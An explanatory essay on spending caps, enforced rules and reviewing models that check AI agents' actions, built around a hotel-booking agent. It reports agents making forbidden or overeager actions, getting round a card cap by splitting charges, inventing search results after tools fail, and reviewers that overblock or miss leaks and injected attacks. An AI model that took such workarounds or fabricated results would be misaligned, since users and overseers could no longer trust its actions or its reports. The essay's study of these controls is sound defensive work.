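In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how enforcing rules affected forbidden actions and task success. They turned the software-checkable parts of three simulated customer-service desks' written policies into formal rules, such as a rule that the customer must have confirmed an exchange. Five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks with and without the rules. The agents made at least 33 forbidden tool calls that took effect without the rules, and none with them. When the software explained its refusals, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the rules, a difference that could be due to chance.

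Another model compared the agents' actions with the full written policies. It still flagged 6.5% of the runs with enforced rules, down from 9.7% without them. Some of the remaining flags were the judging model's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the researchers hadn't turned into rules, so only the agent's judgment could have met them.

### Telling the agent the rules

An agent that hasn't been told about the cap discovers it when the card declines a booking. If the company also states the cap in the agent's instructions, the agent can rule out the $520 room before it tries to pay. The card still declines the charge if the agent forgets the cap.

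Claude Code uses written instructions in a similar way. A project can include an instruction file that both the coding agent and the model reviewing its actions read. According to Anthropic, a line such as "never force push", which forbids overwriting a project's shared history, therefore affects both what the agent attempts and what the reviewer blocks. Operators can give the reviewer further rules in ordinary prose, as they would explain them to a new engineer.

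Anthropic restricts where those further rules can come from. The reviewer ignores any in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions. A hotel agent needs the same protection, so that text on a booking page can't raise the limit.

The company's instructions should tell the agent the cap, the usual price, and what to do if it needs to spend more than the cap, for example "Ask the travel desk if you need more than $500."

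### A second model as reviewer

Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its auto mode replaces most of these prompts with review by a second model. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. The software first applies the operator's deny and ask rules. It then allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect and reverse. The reviewer sees most of what remains, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

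The review has two stages. First, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same evidence again, reasoning step by step, before the software blocks anything.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action and text on a malicious web page can't reach it. A separate filter scans tool results for attempts to hijack the agent and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and results, the reviewer performed worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

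This design would limit which errors a reviewer of hotel bookings can catch. If the employee's message contains the conference dates, the reviewer can compare them with the booking request. If the agent found the dates on the conference website, the reviewer never sees them and can't notice that the booking is for the wrong dates.

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
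|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% figure is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked it to overwrite shared history. Similarly, a reviewer might treat "sort out the hotel" as consent to a non-refundable rate.

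In the later experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

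The figures also depend heavily on the test cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because many were file edits that never reached the reviewer.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area that software enforces, and run without review. An automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behavior. The OpenAI researchers kept it separate from the agent because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat needing approval as one more obstacle. They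 warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer and that it does not check what happens inside the sandbox.

OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox as restrictive as before. The hotel company could likewise let a reviewing model approve bookings under $500 without allowing it to raise the cap.

Review has helped less in other tests. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own product on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reviewing tool calls before they ran cut the share of runs with unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, or to 7.1% when agents could revise a blocked plan. The reviewer wrongly blocked about 2% of safe actions. GPT-5.3 had the highest unsafe rate, which review lowered only from 16.8% to 13.2%.

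### When another reviewer helps

An operator might add a third model to catch what the second misses. If the two reviewers each miss 17% of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only about 3%. The combined rate stays at 17% if they make the same mistakes, such as accepting the same vague consent.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of reviewers on 1,215 access requests, 767 lawful and 448 forbidden. A request passed only if every reviewer allowed it.

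| Reviewers | Forbidden requests allowed | Lawful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one prevented 260 wrong approvals and blocked eight lawful requests. Adding Safeguard to the larger model prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 lawful requests. Whether adding Safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much harm that one wrong approval would do.

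Counting only blocked actions can also make a broken reviewer look better than a working one. In another test, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out the relevant policy and evidence with each decision. In 117 to 124 of 160 cases, its answer was so badly formatted that the software couldn't read it and blocked the action. Hardly any forbidden actions went through, but only 10 to 13 of 80 lawful ones succeeded. When the software forced the answers into the right format, 68 or 69 of the lawful actions succeeded.

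### Minimums that operators cannot loosen

A travel firm that rents the same agent to many companies may want limits that its customers can't remove. In Racioppi's design, anyone who passes authority on can narrow it but never widen it. If the firm's mandate requires confirmation above $500, a customer can lower that threshold to $300 but can't raise it to $800 or turn confirmation off.

In Claude Code, minimum restrictions can easily fail to hold. The reviewer applies "hard" prose rules whatever the user asks for, but an exception or an explicit request can override a "soft" one. Developers can't delete rules their organization imposes, but they can add exceptions that override its soft ones. An operator that replaces the built-in list of hard rules without copying its contents into the new list loses the default ban on leaking data. For an action that must never run, Anthropic advises a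 deny rule in the organization's managed settings. The software applies this rule before the reviewer runs, and nobody can override it.

An enforced minimum works best for actions that almost no customer needs, such as sending passwords to an outside address. It works poorly as a fixed cap on hotel prices, because a reasonable room can cost twice as much in one city as in another. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet too many false refusals may turn the protection off or grant broader permissions, which would leave them less protected than a looser minimum would.

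### After a refusal

When the card declines the $520 room, the agent can look for another room within its scope. If the $280 room has the right dates, the agent should book it and mention the declined charge. If nothing else near the venue is available, it should ask whoever has authority over the limit to raise it, giving the price and the reason. If nobody answers in time, it should report that the booking isn't done.

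An acceptable alternative differs from a workaround in what it achieves. Splitting the charge into two of $260 would be a workaround because it would complete the purchase that the card declined, whereas booking a cheaper room at another hotel would be an acceptable alternative. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, applies a related standard when a necessary tool has failed and there is no other way to complete the task. It requires the agent to report the failure and doesn't accept a workaround presented as a complete result.

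When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent was blocked seven times. It found a safer path after four of the blocks and asked the user after the other three.

The user can then approve the action, but auto mode requires the approval to be specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize overwriting shared history, while "force-push this branch" does. The hotel employee would also have to name the room and the price, and the card cap would still apply until someone who controls the card raised it.

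Explaining a refusal helps the agent respond better. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the agents met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times instead of 34. Even so, they recovered from only 9.1% of refusals.

The wording of a refusal also affects how agents respond. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) measured how often agents declined to answer after a search tool refused to return results. Two agents declined 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning included an invented search finding. The study tested searches rather than payments, but an agent that invents a search result might also invent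 a booking confirmation.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that almost all the variation in how agents handled failed tools was explained by whether the tool signaled the failure or returned empty or damaged data as if it had succeeded. A payment tool should therefore return a clear "declined" message with the reason. It should also distinguish a refusal from a fault, as Claude Code does when its reviewer gives no usable answer, because a fault doesn't indicate whether the purchase was allowed.

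Software can sometimes suggest a permitted alternative to a refused request. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the request, and their program found an allowed change for 88, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. In another of their examples, an agent tries to spend 70 units from an account that has 40 left, so the program proposes 40. A permitted change must still serve the purpose of the purchase. Spending 40 instead of 70 would work for advertising credit but not for a hotel room.

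### Which errors each limit catches

The table assumes a $500 cap per transaction and a reviewing model. Like the one in auto mode, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not web pages or replies.

| Error | Spending cap | Other enforced rules | Agent's judgment | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,900 suite | Stops it | A list of approved rooms stops it | May recognize it as extravagant | May block it as unrequested |
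| A $280 room on the wrong dates | Misses it | A rule on dates stops it | Catches it if the agent checks | Catches it only if the user gave the dates |
| A $520 room split into two charges | Misses it | A running total stops it | Should recognize the workaround | Can see both requests |
| $30 insurance nobody wanted | Misses it | A list of approved items stops it | May treat it as a helpful extra | Can compare it with the request |
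| A booking changed by a false notice online | Limits the loss | A rule on dates stops it | May believe the notice | Never reads the notice, but needs the dates from the user |
| Payment software that charges more than the agent requested | Stops it above $500 | Checks on the request miss it | Can't prevent it | Can't prevent it |
| A passport scan sent to the wrong hotel | Misses it | A list of approved recipients stops it | May notice the wrong address | May block an unfamiliar address |
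| Wrong refund terms in a message to the employee | Misses it | Miss it | May catch it | Misses it |

Most of the entries under "other enforced rules" depend on somebody having written the right rule in advance. The entries for the two models describe what the models could catch, but the error rates above show that they will often miss it.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 correct purchases and 20 wrong ones. Sixteen of the wrong purchases cost $100 each and four cost $2,000 each, and the company loses the full price of any that go through. A cap stops every purchase over $500, including 30 of the correct ones. The agent's judgment catches 75% of the wrong purchases at each price, but the agent also needlessly pauses 2% of the correct purchases that the cap doesn't stop.

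| | Wrong purchases that go through | Money lost | Correct purchases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | $9,600 | 0 |
| Cap alone | 16 | $1,600 | 30 |
| Judgment alone | 5 | $2,400 | 20 |
| Both | 4 | $400 | About 49 |
| Both, but the cap weakens judgment to 50% | 8 | $800 | About 49 |

Judgment alone lets through fewer errors than the cap alone but loses more money, because one of its five errors costs $2,000. With both, only four $100 errors remain.

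In the last row, the cap has made the agent less careful. Eight errors go through, compared with five under judgment alone, but the company loses a third as much. In this example, the cap would save money even if it eliminated the agent's judgment, since the company loses $1,600 with the cap alone and $2,400 with judgment alone.

That result depends on how often the agent attempts expensive mistakes. If it attempted a wrong $2,000 purchase less often than about once in 1,275 purchases, the weakened agent with a cap would lose more than the careful agent without one.

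Stopping correct purchases also has a cost. Compared with judgment alone, using both saves $2,000 but stops about 29 more correct purchases, so the cap pays for itself if each of those stops costs less than about $69. A $3 review is far below that. But if a stop loses the company the last room near the venue, it could cost more, and the company would do better to raise the cap for such bookings.

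The table also assumes that no error the company stops is later approved. Suppose instead that a person reviews each stopped purchase and approves half of the wrong ones. The average loss rises to $5,600 with the cap alone, $6,000 with judgment alone, and $5,000 with both. Using both still gives the lowest loss, but the inattentive reviewer costs the company far more than leaving out either the cap or the agent's judgment would have.

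### When the harm has no price

If the four $2,000 purchases were instead four emails that would send employees' passport scans to the wrong hotel, a spending cap would stop none of them, because emails cost nothing. Judgment that catches 75% of errors would let one email through, and adding the cap wouldn't change that if the agent's judgment stayed the same. If the cap weakened that judgment to 50%, two emails would go through, and the number of $100 errors would double from four to eight. In the original example, the cap saved money even when it made the agent less careful, but here it would save nothing and let more errors through. The unsettled question of whether limits weaken judgment therefore matters most for agents whose worst mistakes aren't purchases.

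Other enforced limits can still help if software can check something besides the price. The company could let the agent send passport scans only to hotels where it has a confirmed booking, or limit how many scans it can send in a day. Auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another.

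The company also can't easily tell the agent how cautious to be, because the rule for when to ask requires a figure for the loss, and there is no agreed figure for the harm from a leaked passport. The company could choose a figure high enough that the agent nearly always asks, or require approval for every message that contains personal documents.

An agent can cause harm without calling a tool. Sankar and colleagues tested their checks against attacks that tried to make an agent misbehave. When the harm was in the agent's written reply, the attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the checks and 41.0% without them. The hotel agent spends nothing and calls no tool if it wrongly assures an employee with a severe peanut allergy that the restaurant is safe for her. Preventing that mistake depends on the agent's judgment, or on someone who checks the reply before she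 relies on it.
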